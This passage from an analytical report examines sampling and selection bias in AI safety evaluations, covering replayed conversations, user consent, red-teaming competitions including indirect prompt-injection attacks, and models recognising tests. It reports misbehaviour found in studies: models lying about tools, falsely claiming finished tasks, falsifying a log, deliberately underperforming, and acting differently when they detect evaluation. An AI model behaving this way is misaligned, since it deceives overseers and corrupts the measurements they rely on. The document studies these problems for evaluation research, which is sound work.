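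*CaTS-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can describe data that change over time, is a more ambiguous case. It compared five models on questions that Qwen 2.5 Omni had got right and questions it had got wrong. All five did worse on the questions Qwen had missed, which the paper takes as evidence that those questions are hard in general. But the ranking of the five almost reversed. InternVL 2.5 scored highest on the questions Qwen had got right (72%) and lowest on the ones it had missed (43%). Scores on the missed questions were all within six points, so chance may explain some of the reversal.

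### Stress tests and failure rates

OpenAI defends its Challenging Prompts by saying they serve another purpose. A stress test should concentrate on the situations where a model is most likely to do harm, and these may be too rare to show up in a random sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and presents it as a complement to stress tests. *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, an outside commentary on a later model, approves of building the tests around the hardest cases, since a test that every model passes is of little use.

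This is a good defence of using the prompts to check whether known failures have gone away, but a weaker defence of using them to compare models. The GPT-5.4 system card describes GPT-5.4 as generally on par with GPT-5.2 on the Challenging Prompts, with significant improvements on self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing. In production, those two categories improved only modestly, while hateful content more than doubled, from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 replies. The test score for hate had moved in the same direction, from 2.1% to 5.7%, but a reader of the summary would not have expected hateful content to double.

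OpenAI still used Challenging Prompts for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and repeated its warning about error rates. In a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused more often than two earlier models. OpenAI notes that the earlier models' lower scores were expected because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Some of Astra's lead therefore comes from how the prompts were chosen, although it also did better against attackers that adapted to its replies.

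A developer can get both kinds of information by oversampling risky conversations and then weighting the results to correct for it, which Williams and colleagues suggest for rare harms. In the invented example, the developer could keep all 1,000 prompts on which the old model failed, add a random tenth of the other 99,000, and use inverse-probability weighting to count each added prompt as ten. The new model would fail on 250 of the old failures. It would also fail on about 75 of the added prompts, 25 that are hard for both models and 50 that are hard only for the new one, and these would count as 750. The total is 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations, which is the correct rate of 1%. The weighted sample would still miss a failure that no earlier conversation could trigger, such as one involving a tool that the old model didn't have.

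## Conversations from users who agreed to share them

Deployment simulation selects conversations regardless of how the old model replied, but it can only replay conversations that OpenAI has permission to use. Some users refuse permission, and others stop using ChatGPT. If the model fails more often for these people, the forecast will underestimate the failure rate for users as a whole.

### How a conversation reaches the evaluators

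Williams and colleagues excluded users who had refused permission, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees, conversations with file attachments, Temporary Chats, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, through which other companies build the models into their own software. They say their production estimates best represent the "filtered slice" of traffic that remained.

| Condition for entering the sample | When it is settled |
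|---|---|
| The user chose ChatGPT, not Codex or the API | Before the conversation |
| The account is not an Enterprise or employee account | Before the conversation |
| The user allows OpenAI to use the data | At any time, including after a bad reply |
| The user did not choose a Temporary Chat | Before the first message |
| The user did not attach a file | Before the reply |
| The user has not stopped using ChatGPT | After earlier replies |

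A replay uses conversations selected before the new model writes anything, so the model's behaviour cannot affect which conversations are in the forecast. It can affect the production rates that researchers compare with the forecast, because a user who gets a bad reply from the new model can turn off data sharing or leave. For GPT-5.4, the researchers started measuring seven days after release, so their sample excludes anyone who tried the model and quit ChatGPT in the first week.

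The exclusions also remove much of the professional use. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI also warns that its *Signals individual data*, a set of usage statistics that leaves out Enterprise and Codex, probably underrepresents business and technical uses. The simulation probably underrepresents them too.

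People who keep using a chatbot also differ from those who don't. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. The most active users did more programming and professional writing than the others. They had used Copilot differently from early on, and individual habits changed little. If ChatGPT users are similar, the mix of tasks will change when occasional users leave, even if the remaining users keep the same habits.

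### Replaying WildChat

WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI used in one of its tests of o1, comes from people who gave more explicit consent. The researchers offered two free chatbots, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face from April 2023 to May 2024 (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, *WildChat*, 2024). Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to the collection and possible publication of their conversations. The researchers collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses.

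Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use WildChat in place of OpenAI's private data. They took 100,000 random conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The resulting forecasts differed from the production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations (p = 0.00014). The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

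*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a separate OpenAI analysis that added o3 and GPT-5, so its figures are not directly comparable. Across 19 categories of misbehaviour, the correlation between WildChat rates and production rates was 0.65. Some of this correlation arises because certain failures are rare everywhere, since the rates range over four orders of magnitude. More usefully, the WildChat rates also reflected some of the differences between models. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the WildChat and production rankings had an average correlation of 0.57.

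WildChat did worst in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. Sheahan and Carroll also report that 95% of all predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, so a few very large errors probably account for much of that difference. WildChat's poor predictions of agentic failures are still unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

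### Consent is only one of the differences

These results can't show how much of WildChat's extra error comes from including only users who agreed to share their conversations, because those conversations also differ from recent ChatGPT traffic in several other ways.

| Difference | WildChat | OpenAI's production sample | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Users agreed to publication | Users allowed data use for model improvement | Compare people who do and don't share data, on the same product in the same weeks |
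| Age | 2023–24 | 2025–26 | Replay ChatGPT conversations from 2023–24 |
| Setting | Free chatbot with no account | ChatGPT | Require an account from a random half of visitors |
| Tasks | Mostly short chats, many about writing | Current ChatGPT use, including web search | Reweight WildChat to match ChatGPT's mix of tasks |

Because the WildChat data is old, a new model tested on its longer conversations has to continue from replies that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote, and it would probably have handled those conversations differently.

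Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot using only conversations from before September 2024, so the two sets of data are roughly the same age. Even among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, and programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. WildChat's unusual mix of tasks is therefore not just a result of its age. But Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search service, which may explain some of the difference.

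Researchers also disagree about which way volunteering would bias the data. Sheahan and Carroll expected people who agreed to share their chats to have fewer sensitive conversations. Zhao and colleagues thought anonymity might attract people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a service that required registration. *Trust No Bot* (2024) similarly suggests that WildChat's data collection may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that free access without a login may have drawn people with lower incomes or from countries that ban ChatGPT.

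The data offer some evidence that anonymity mattered. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had chosen to post online. Users volunteered their conversations in both cases, so consent alone is a poor guide to how sensitive the conversations are. What users agreed to and whether anyone could identify them probably matter more.

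### The benchmark leaves out the same people

Williams and colleagues calculated the benchmark production rates only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, so even a perfect forecast from WildChat would not show that excluding everyone else causes no bias. The main simulation has the same limitation, since its forecasts and benchmark both exclude people who refuse.

OpenAI says the simulation addresses sampling bias by using prompts that are representative of recent usage. That is a reasonable claim about the bias from collecting an old model's failures, but not about the bias from consent, because the prompts come only from people who share their data.

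Suppose 80% of conversations come from people who share their data, and the model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 of those conversations. In the other 20%, it misbehaves in 40 of every 100,000. The true rate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 per 100,000. If the simulation forecasts 10 per 100,000 and the researchers then measure 10 in the shared production conversations, the forecast looks perfect, but the true rate is 1.6 times as high.

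More generally, let c be the share of conversations that researchers can see, and k the failure rate in the unseen conversations divided by the rate in the seen ones. Then

true rate / measured rate = c + (1 − c)k.

If c is 0.8, the measured rate can be at most 1.25 times the true rate, which happens when the unseen conversations never go wrong. But the measured rate could also be far too low. If it were 10 per 100,000 and every unseen reply were bad, the true rate would be 20,008 per 100,000. That extreme is absurd, but worst-case limits have to include it. They were informative for the reasoning tests but are nearly useless for rare failures, so evaluators need some evidence about k.

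### When consent distorts the result

Whether consent causes selection bias depends on why people share or withhold their conversations. In the table below, "shared" means available to researchers. The last column assumes the developer assigned the two models at random.

| Reason for sharing or withholding | Causal graph | Measured failure rate | Comparison of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitude to privacy, unrelated to failures | attitude → shared; task → bad reply | Correct | Correct |
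| Sensitive topic | shared ← topic → bad reply | Can be wrong | Can be wrong if the gap between the models varies by topic |
| Bad reply | bad reply → shared | Wrong | No false difference, but a real one can appear too large or too small |
| Bad reply and which model wrote it | model → shared ← bad reply | Wrong | Can show a false difference |

If people who dislike sharing data ask for the same things as everyone else and get bad replies just as often, leaving them out makes the sample smaller but doesn't bias it.

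The second case is selection without a collider. Someone might use a Temporary Chat for a medical worry and an ordinary chat for a recipe, so the sample can miss sensitive conversations even from people who usually share their data. Weighting by topic would correct the rate if exchangeability held and the developer knew the mix of topics in the unshared conversations. OpenAI's usage statistics can't provide that mix, because they also exclude users who opted out of sharing messages for model training.

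In the last two cases, the reply affects what researchers see. For example, OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its usage statistics, and a user might delete a conversation because the reply was offensive. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 1,000 conversations to each of two models, and each model gives a bad reply in 100 of them. Users delete half of the conversations with bad replies for each model. Each model's log then has 50 bad replies in 950 conversations, or 5.3%. The true rate is 10%, but the logs correctly show no difference between the models.

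Now suppose only the new model's interface has a prominent delete button, and users of the old model delete nothing. The old model's log still shows 10% but the new model's shows 5.3%, so the new model looks almost twice as safe. Whether a conversation stays in the log is a collider, because it depends on both the model and the quality of the reply.

Opting out or leaving may have a slower effect, since it can remove a user's later conversations while the bad reply stays in the log. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users who each have one conversation a week, half have hard tasks, on which the model fails 10% of the time, and half have easy tasks, on which it fails 2% of the time. Everyone who gets a bad reply leaves. The failure rate starts at 6%, but after ten weeks about 174 users with hard tasks and 409 with easy tasks remain, and the rate has fallen to 4.4% even though the model has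 not improved.

The Challenging Prompts have roughly the opposite problem. They contain too many of the old model's failures, whereas these conversations contain too few, because the failures drove away the users most likely to encounter them. A developer who replays these conversations with a new model will correctly forecast its failure rate for the users who stayed, but the forecast will be too low if the users who left come back to try the new model.

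### Consent in medical research

Medical researchers have studied this problem directly, because they sometimes have records for patients who refused as well as those who agreed. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies that had asked some or all of their 161,604 eligible patients for access to their records. Overall, 66.9% of eligible patients consented, and rates in individual studies ranged from 37% to 93%.

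People who consented often differed from those who didn't, but not in any consistent direction. All six studies that examined health found a difference. In two, participants had more disability or other illness than non-participants, and in two they had less disability. *REPRESENT*, a later study of more than 40,000 Swiss hospital patients, found that the 36% who consented were older, better off and had more illnesses, but were less likely to have dementia or to misuse drugs.

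Most of this research compares patients' traits, which doesn't show how much a study's result would change. *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026) also compared outcomes, using 2,202 American veterans who were having a first prostate biopsy. Researchers had asked the men to join a separate study that involved giving blood, and an ethics board had allowed the team to use everyone's medical records without written consent. The biopsy found cancer in 58% of the 1,238 men who agreed to join the blood study and 69% of the 964 who did not. A study of only the consenting men would therefore have reported a cancer rate of 58% instead of the 63% found among all the men.

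Adjusting for age, blood-test results and other measured traits did not remove the difference. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.41, so the odds of cancer were 59% lower among men who consented. A combined estimate would normally fall between the paper's separate estimates for Black men (0.78) and other men (0.53), but this one is below both. Still, all three are below 1, which suggests that weighting by these traits would not have fully corrected the cancer rate.

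Requiring consent can also remove a whole group from a dataset. Macleod and Watt (2008), in *The impact of consent on observational research*, reanalysed their own study of breast cancer care using only the women who had later given consent. The smaller dataset contained no women whose cancer was locally advanced or had spread when they first sought care, so the positivity assumption fails for them.

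The way researchers ask for consent also affects who takes part. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a trial that randomly assigned patients with angina to opt-in or opt-out recruitment. Attendance was 38% in the opt-in group and 50% in the opt-out group, which was in poorer health. WildChat required users to opt in, while individual ChatGPT users share their data unless they opt out. ChatGPT's approach therefore probably captures a broader range of people, though an angina trial can't show whether it captures more of the conversations that go wrong.

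### Who opts out

There appears to be no published figure for how many ChatGPT users have opted out of sharing, and no published comparison of their conversations with those of other users. Surveys offer only indirect evidence. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 58% were uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations. DuckDuckGo sells privacy as a feature of its chatbot service, so it has an interest in this result.

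The same survey found that 53% of respondents did not know, or were unsure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Many people who would object to sharing their data are probably sharing it anyway, which should make the sample more representative than the level of discomfort suggests. Opting out may therefore depend as much on knowing about the setting as on having something to hide.

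Companies can change who is in the sample by changing the default data-sharing setting. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that Anthropic began using conversations with Claude for training in 2025 unless users opted out. Williams and colleagues note that privacy changes can alter which conversations are available to replay. A measured failure rate could therefore rise or fall after such a change even if the model and its users stayed the same.

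When researchers cannot avoid asking for consent, Kho and colleagues recommend that they collect a small set of important facts about everyone eligible, including people who refuse. An AI developer could similarly publish the share of conversations that each exclusion removes, along with basic totals such as their length and country, if its privacy terms allow this. These totals would reveal little about how sensitive the conversations were, but readers could use the share to judge how much the missing conversations might matter. If 5% of conversations were missing, their failure rate would have to be 21 times the measured rate for the overall rate to be double the measured one. If 30% were missing, a little over four times would be enough.

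## Red-team exercises and the people who take part

Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, unlike most of the people whose chats OpenAI replays. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to military war games, where the red team played the enemy, and describes how it spread to cybersecurity before AI developers adopted it.

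Red-teaming began as a way to find out what could go wrong. Many evaluators now also report the share of attempts that succeeded and use it to compare models. That share depends on who took part, what the organisers asked and paid them to do, and which attempts the organisers counted.

### How participants join

For red-teaming, developers use their own staff, invite outside experts, hire crowdworkers (people paid to do short online tasks) or hold public competitions with prizes. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. They included in-house and outsourced red-teamers, engineers, product managers and an expert on crisis management, and more than half had under a year's experience.

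Red-team competitions attract people who hope to win. The one described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to succeed. Prizes for speed and the number of successes give participants a reason to repeat what already works, while prizes for being first encourage them to look for something new.

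People usually sign up for a red-team exercise before the tested model has replied to them, so recruitment by itself cannot cause selection on the model's behaviour. But the model's replies can affect how long people keep trying and which attempts they submit.

### Anthropic's 2022 exercise

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in unusual detail. The researchers recruited 324 American crowdworkers, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. The workers made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful, and judged about 35% of the attempts successful.

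That figure mostly describes a small group, because about 50 workers, 15% of the total, made roughly 80% of the attempts. If these workers succeeded 40% of the time and everyone else succeeded 20% of the time, the success rate across attempts would be 36% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20%), but the average across workers would be 23% (0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 20%).

Pay also affected what people tried. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some reused one request many times, changing a few words. Ganguli and colleagues considered these attempts low-quality, but each one counts as much as a carefully planned conversation.

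At each turn, the assistant offered two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. This selection was a sensible way to find failures faster, but it makes the success rate higher than it would be for an attacker who saw only one reply. For example, if each reply independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, at least one of the two would be harmful 19% of the time.

The comparison between models is more reliable because the researchers assigned models to workers at random, so skilled workers could not seek out the weaker models. Among models trained on human feedback, the larger ones were harder to attack, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in workers' skill.

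Some kinds of failure were missing from the crowdworkers' data. The models had been trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code. Anthropic's staff, testing the models informally, also found a type of successful attack that did not appear in the data. Weighting the workers to match the American population would not have added this attack. About two-thirds of the 115 workers who answered a survey had a college degree, compared with a third of the population. The researchers could not check whether background affected what people tried, because they had collected the data anonymously.

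### Average attackers and the best attacker

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that a success rate means little until evaluators say what it estimates. Evaluators need to specify what counts as a success, which harmful goals they care about, and what resources the attacker has. Readers of a red-teaming report may take the rate to estimate any of three quantities.

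| Estimand | Whose behaviour matters | What the evaluators need |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate among ordinary users | Everyone who uses the model | A representative sample of ordinary conversations |
| Success rate of a typical attacker | Everyone who tries to misuse the model | A representative sample of attackers and a fixed number of attempts for each |
| Whether any determined attacker can succeed | The most capable attackers | Skilled participants with enough time and access |

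Red-teaming is a poor way to estimate how often a model fails for ordinary users. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) grouped by topic the conversations from three red-teaming exercises and a set that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Requests for advice or recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 flagged conversations (30%) but only 20 of the 3,767 from Anthropic's exercise (0.5%). Each of those 20 would have to count about 57 times to match the share among flagged conversations. The flagged conversations include only failures that a user noticed and reported, so they are not a random sample either. Still, the difference is so large that Anthropic's data could provide very little evidence about failures on requests for advice or recommendations.

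Estimating how often a typical attacker succeeds requires a representative sample of attackers, and nobody has one. Van Alten and colleagues could weight UK Biobank's volunteers because a census described the people who didn't take part. There is no census of people who try to misuse AI models, and crowdworkers following instructions may differ from them in skill and motive.

Representativeness matters much less when the question is whether any determined attacker can succeed. One genuine success by anyone is enough to show that an attacker can, and a representative team may be less likely to achieve one. Suppose that of 1,000 potential attackers, 998 could never succeed and two could succeed easily. A random sample of 50 would miss both of them about 90% of the time, so a developer would do better to look for people like those two.

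The answer also depends on effort. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a request that works 1% of the time. With 392 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98%. They chose 392 because of a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method obtained 392 replies to each request and the evaluators scored the most promising one, while the second obtained a single reply. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them does not show which method is better.

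An evaluator also cannot work out the result of many attempts from the average result of one. For example, one model might give a harmful reply to every harmful request 1% of the time, while another always complies with one request in 100 and never with the rest. On a single attempt at each request, both fail 1% of the time. After 392 attempts at each, an attacker will have succeeded on about 98% of requests to the first model but still only 1% of requests to the second.

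### Recruiting the people a failure would harm

Some harms are easier for the people they affect to recognise. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea by having people try to make a model produce hate speech or stereotypes about groups defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group made half the attempts and outsiders made the other half. The two sets of people did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded.

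Who judged the conversations made some difference. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of the conversations they rated, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be chance. Group members were more likely to object when the model referred to their group indirectly or repeated a supposedly positive stereotype.

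A difference between raters is a difference in measurement, so changing which conversations enter the sample would not remove it. Automated judges can cause the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where h is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attackers truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time for both. If h is 90% and f is 30% for one model, its measured rate is 60%. If they are 76% and 16% for the other, its measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

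Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited only people targeted by a stereotype. Their 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Participants drew on their own experience. One had worked as a private tutor and knew that some parents wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The participants made 82 attempts in sessions of about 45 minutes and judged 52 successful.

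The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that outsiders would have found fewer failures. The participants were also far from a random sample. Kim and colleagues chose them from 117 volunteers, asked applicants about distressing experiences of the stereotype, and excluded seven who showed signs of being at risk of renewed trauma. Even so, participants' distress rose significantly during the task, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of them. Excluding vulnerable people was right, but the study probably understates how distressing the work would be across the whole group the stereotype affects. The screening may also have removed people who had experienced the worst forms of the stereotype.

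### What the organisers ask for

Two exercises can produce different results even with identical participants. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. Some instructions asked for any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk and defined it in detail.

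Feffer and colleagues then simulated 22,500 attempts in which an AI model played the attacker. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and rewrote each set in nine versions, each naming one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. The attacker followed the resulting 45 sets of instructions against five models. The same model made every attempt in the main experiment, so differences in results between the sets of instructions cannot be due to who took part.

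The attacker's success rate varied with the instructions, from 12.5% to 22.7%, depending on the harm they named and how precisely they named it. A typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. Both factors are rough estimates because there were only three kinds of harm and five models.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because an exercise about psychological harm measures something different from one about physical harm. The instructions change the mix of prompts before the tested model acts. In causal epidemiology, this is selection without a collider, and it becomes a problem when readers apply the result to harm in general.

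The simulated attacker succeeded 21.7% of the time with instructions that included examples, compared with 14.4% with instructions that did not. The researchers did not vary this feature independently. Whether a set of instructions included examples depended on which of the five exercises it came from, so something else about those exercises could explain the difference. Human red-teamers might also respond to instructions differently from the simulated attacker.

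### Counting only the successes

The clearest opportunity for collider bias comes after the model has replied, when participants decide what to submit. Suppose beginners and experts each make 100 attempts, and five succeed in each group. The beginners submit everything, so 5% of their submissions are successful. The experts can tell when an attempt has failed, and submit the five successes and five doubtful cases, so 50% of theirs are successful. The experts look ten times as effective although they are no better at attacking the model. The causal graph is

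experience → submitted ← success.

In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants saw the model's reply to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Participants submitted 67,634 of these, and 8,648 succeeded. Successes made up 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of attempts.

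Dziemian and colleagues sensibly report the rate per attempt. It could be slightly too low, because nobody judged the attempts that participants kept back, but the prizes gave people a reason to submit anything that seemed to work. The researchers also hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't choose targets by reputation. They warn that effort was still uneven, that a few skilled people had a large influence, and that the rates do not measure how secure the models are in real use.

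If the organisers had published only the successful attacks, readers could not have calculated success rates. Participants made about 19,600 attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and succeeded in 8.5% of them, compared with 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate against Gemini was 17 times as high, but a list of successes would have contained about 28 times as many against Gemini, partly because people attacked it more often.

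A collection of successful attacks can also mislead researchers about the attacks themselves. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus. The researchers suggest that successful attacks on resistant models exploit more fundamental weaknesses.

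Selection could produce some of this pattern. In the invented figures below, participants make the same attempts against both models.

| Model | Strong attacks that succeed | Weak attacks that succeed | Strong attacks as a share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 10 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 91% |
| Vulnerable | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% |

Success is a collider because it depends on both the strength of the attack and the vulnerability of the model. Among all attempts, the two are unrelated. Among the successes, attacks on the resistant model are stronger on average, and so more likely to work elsewhere, only because weak attacks rarely get through. In the real competition, participants may also have made better attempts against the resistant models, and data on successes alone cannot separate these explanations. Some successes were also partly luck. Many failed when the researchers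 repeated them on the same model, much as an old model doesn't repeat all its failures when a developer reruns the prompts.

Publication can introduce further selection. If organisers publish only attempts that are successful or novel, novelty will seem to make attacks less effective, just as expertise seemed to make conversations less harmful in the "expert or harmful" log. Developers may also withhold successes. Ganguli and colleagues say that most organisations have strong incentives not to share their findings, which can be offensive or embarrassing.

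### When a red team finds nothing

A red team that finds nothing provides much less evidence than one that shows a failure is possible. Bengio and colleagues state that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low", and note that flaws often escape detection, especially when the team has limited access or resources. They add that the result can depend on the team's composition and instructions, the number of attack rounds, and the tools available to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red-teaming effective but also notes that teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

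In Gray Swan's competition, nobody succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. That is some evidence of resistance, because participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But the total number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked, so more attempts might well have produced a success in some of the 24.

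A red team also cannot find failures that nobody thought to look for. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use red-teaming datasets, and concluded that the practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the setting in which people use a model, the kind of interaction and the users themselves. Feffer and colleagues similarly argue that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions did not cover.

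A null result is more informative when the organisers disclose the instructions, the participants' expertise and the number of attempts, including the unsuccessful ones. If skilled people with good access spent weeks on one kind of harm and found nothing, the developer has learned something about that harm. To turn this into an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, the developer would need a statistical model of rare failures and a way to relate the red team's prompts to real conversations.

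## When being tested changes the model's behaviour

Red-team prompts rarely look like ordinary conversations, and a model may reply differently for that reason. The corrections described so far assume that a prompt gets the same reply, on average, whether an evaluator or an ordinary user sends it.

Take two models that each misbehave in 2% of real conversations. The older one behaves the same way under test, but the newer one recognises a test half the time and then never misbehaves. On a perfectly random sample of real prompts, the older model scores 2% and the newer one 1%. The newer model looks twice as safe, although users would see no difference. The causal graph is

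being tested → recognition of the test → reply.

There is no collider here, because the developer kept every sampled case, and the sample has the same make-up as real use.

### The effect of being studied

The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour caused by knowing they are being studied. It is named after a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where researchers in the 1920s and 1930s altered the lighting and working hours, and output seemed to rise after almost every change. Later researchers have disputed that reading of the data. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) likens evaluation awareness to the Hawthorne effect and to demand characteristics, the cues participants use to guess what a study is looking for.

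The second comparison may be closer. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on the open model GPT-OSS-20b. Pushing the model's internal activations towards sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised evaluation awareness about as much as pushing them towards scheming. So a model that acts differently in a test may not be trying to deceive anyone.

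The effect is in one respect easier to study in models than in people. Researchers can give a model the same prompt a thousand times, change one cue, and compare the replies, whereas a person who has learned about a study cannot unlearn it.

### How well models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 while testing deployment simulation. They gave complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also used monitoring models to check GPT-5.2's reasoning. One checked for statements that GPT-5.2 was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it misbehaves. Another checked for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about oversight, such as how someone might grade or monitor the reply.

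| Measure | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that the detector labelled as tests | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The traditional tests included mathematics problems, coding tasks and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. When GPT-5.2 replayed real conversations instead, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production figures.

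The detector's near-perfect score means that these tests are easy to tell from real use, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed while taking them. The researchers showed the detector each finished transcript and asked it directly whether the transcript came from a test. It relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It labelled almost every transcript from the ability tests as a test, yet the monitor found no mention of an alignment test in GPT-5.2's reasoning in those transcripts. Many of the detector's mistakes on production conversations involved people casually trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

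A model can also be aware that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a method that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 to translate internal activations into text. The method found signs of awareness more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. However, the 5% threshold is only slightly above the rate in ordinary conversations, where the method found such signs about 4% of the time. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its later model Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

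### Changing what the model believes

Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes what the model does, and a correlation between recognition and behaviour is weak evidence that it does. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked the company's o3 model through training. Over one stage, in which o3 was not trained on alignment tests, the share of its replies to such tests that mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of the tests, misbehaviour stayed about as common or increased.

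Between the end of that stage and o3's release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test of whether the model would falsify a log. In a test of deliberate underperformance, both rose, metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. If awareness made o3 behave better, the two rates should have moved in opposite directions, unless other effects of training were larger.

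The simplest experiment for separating these influences is to tell the model whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that researchers had trained to produce a marker in tests. A line in the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. A line about deployment had much less effect, perhaps because evaluators can also test a deployed model. Because the researchers trained the model to react this way, the result is better evidence about which instructions work than about how ordinary models behave.

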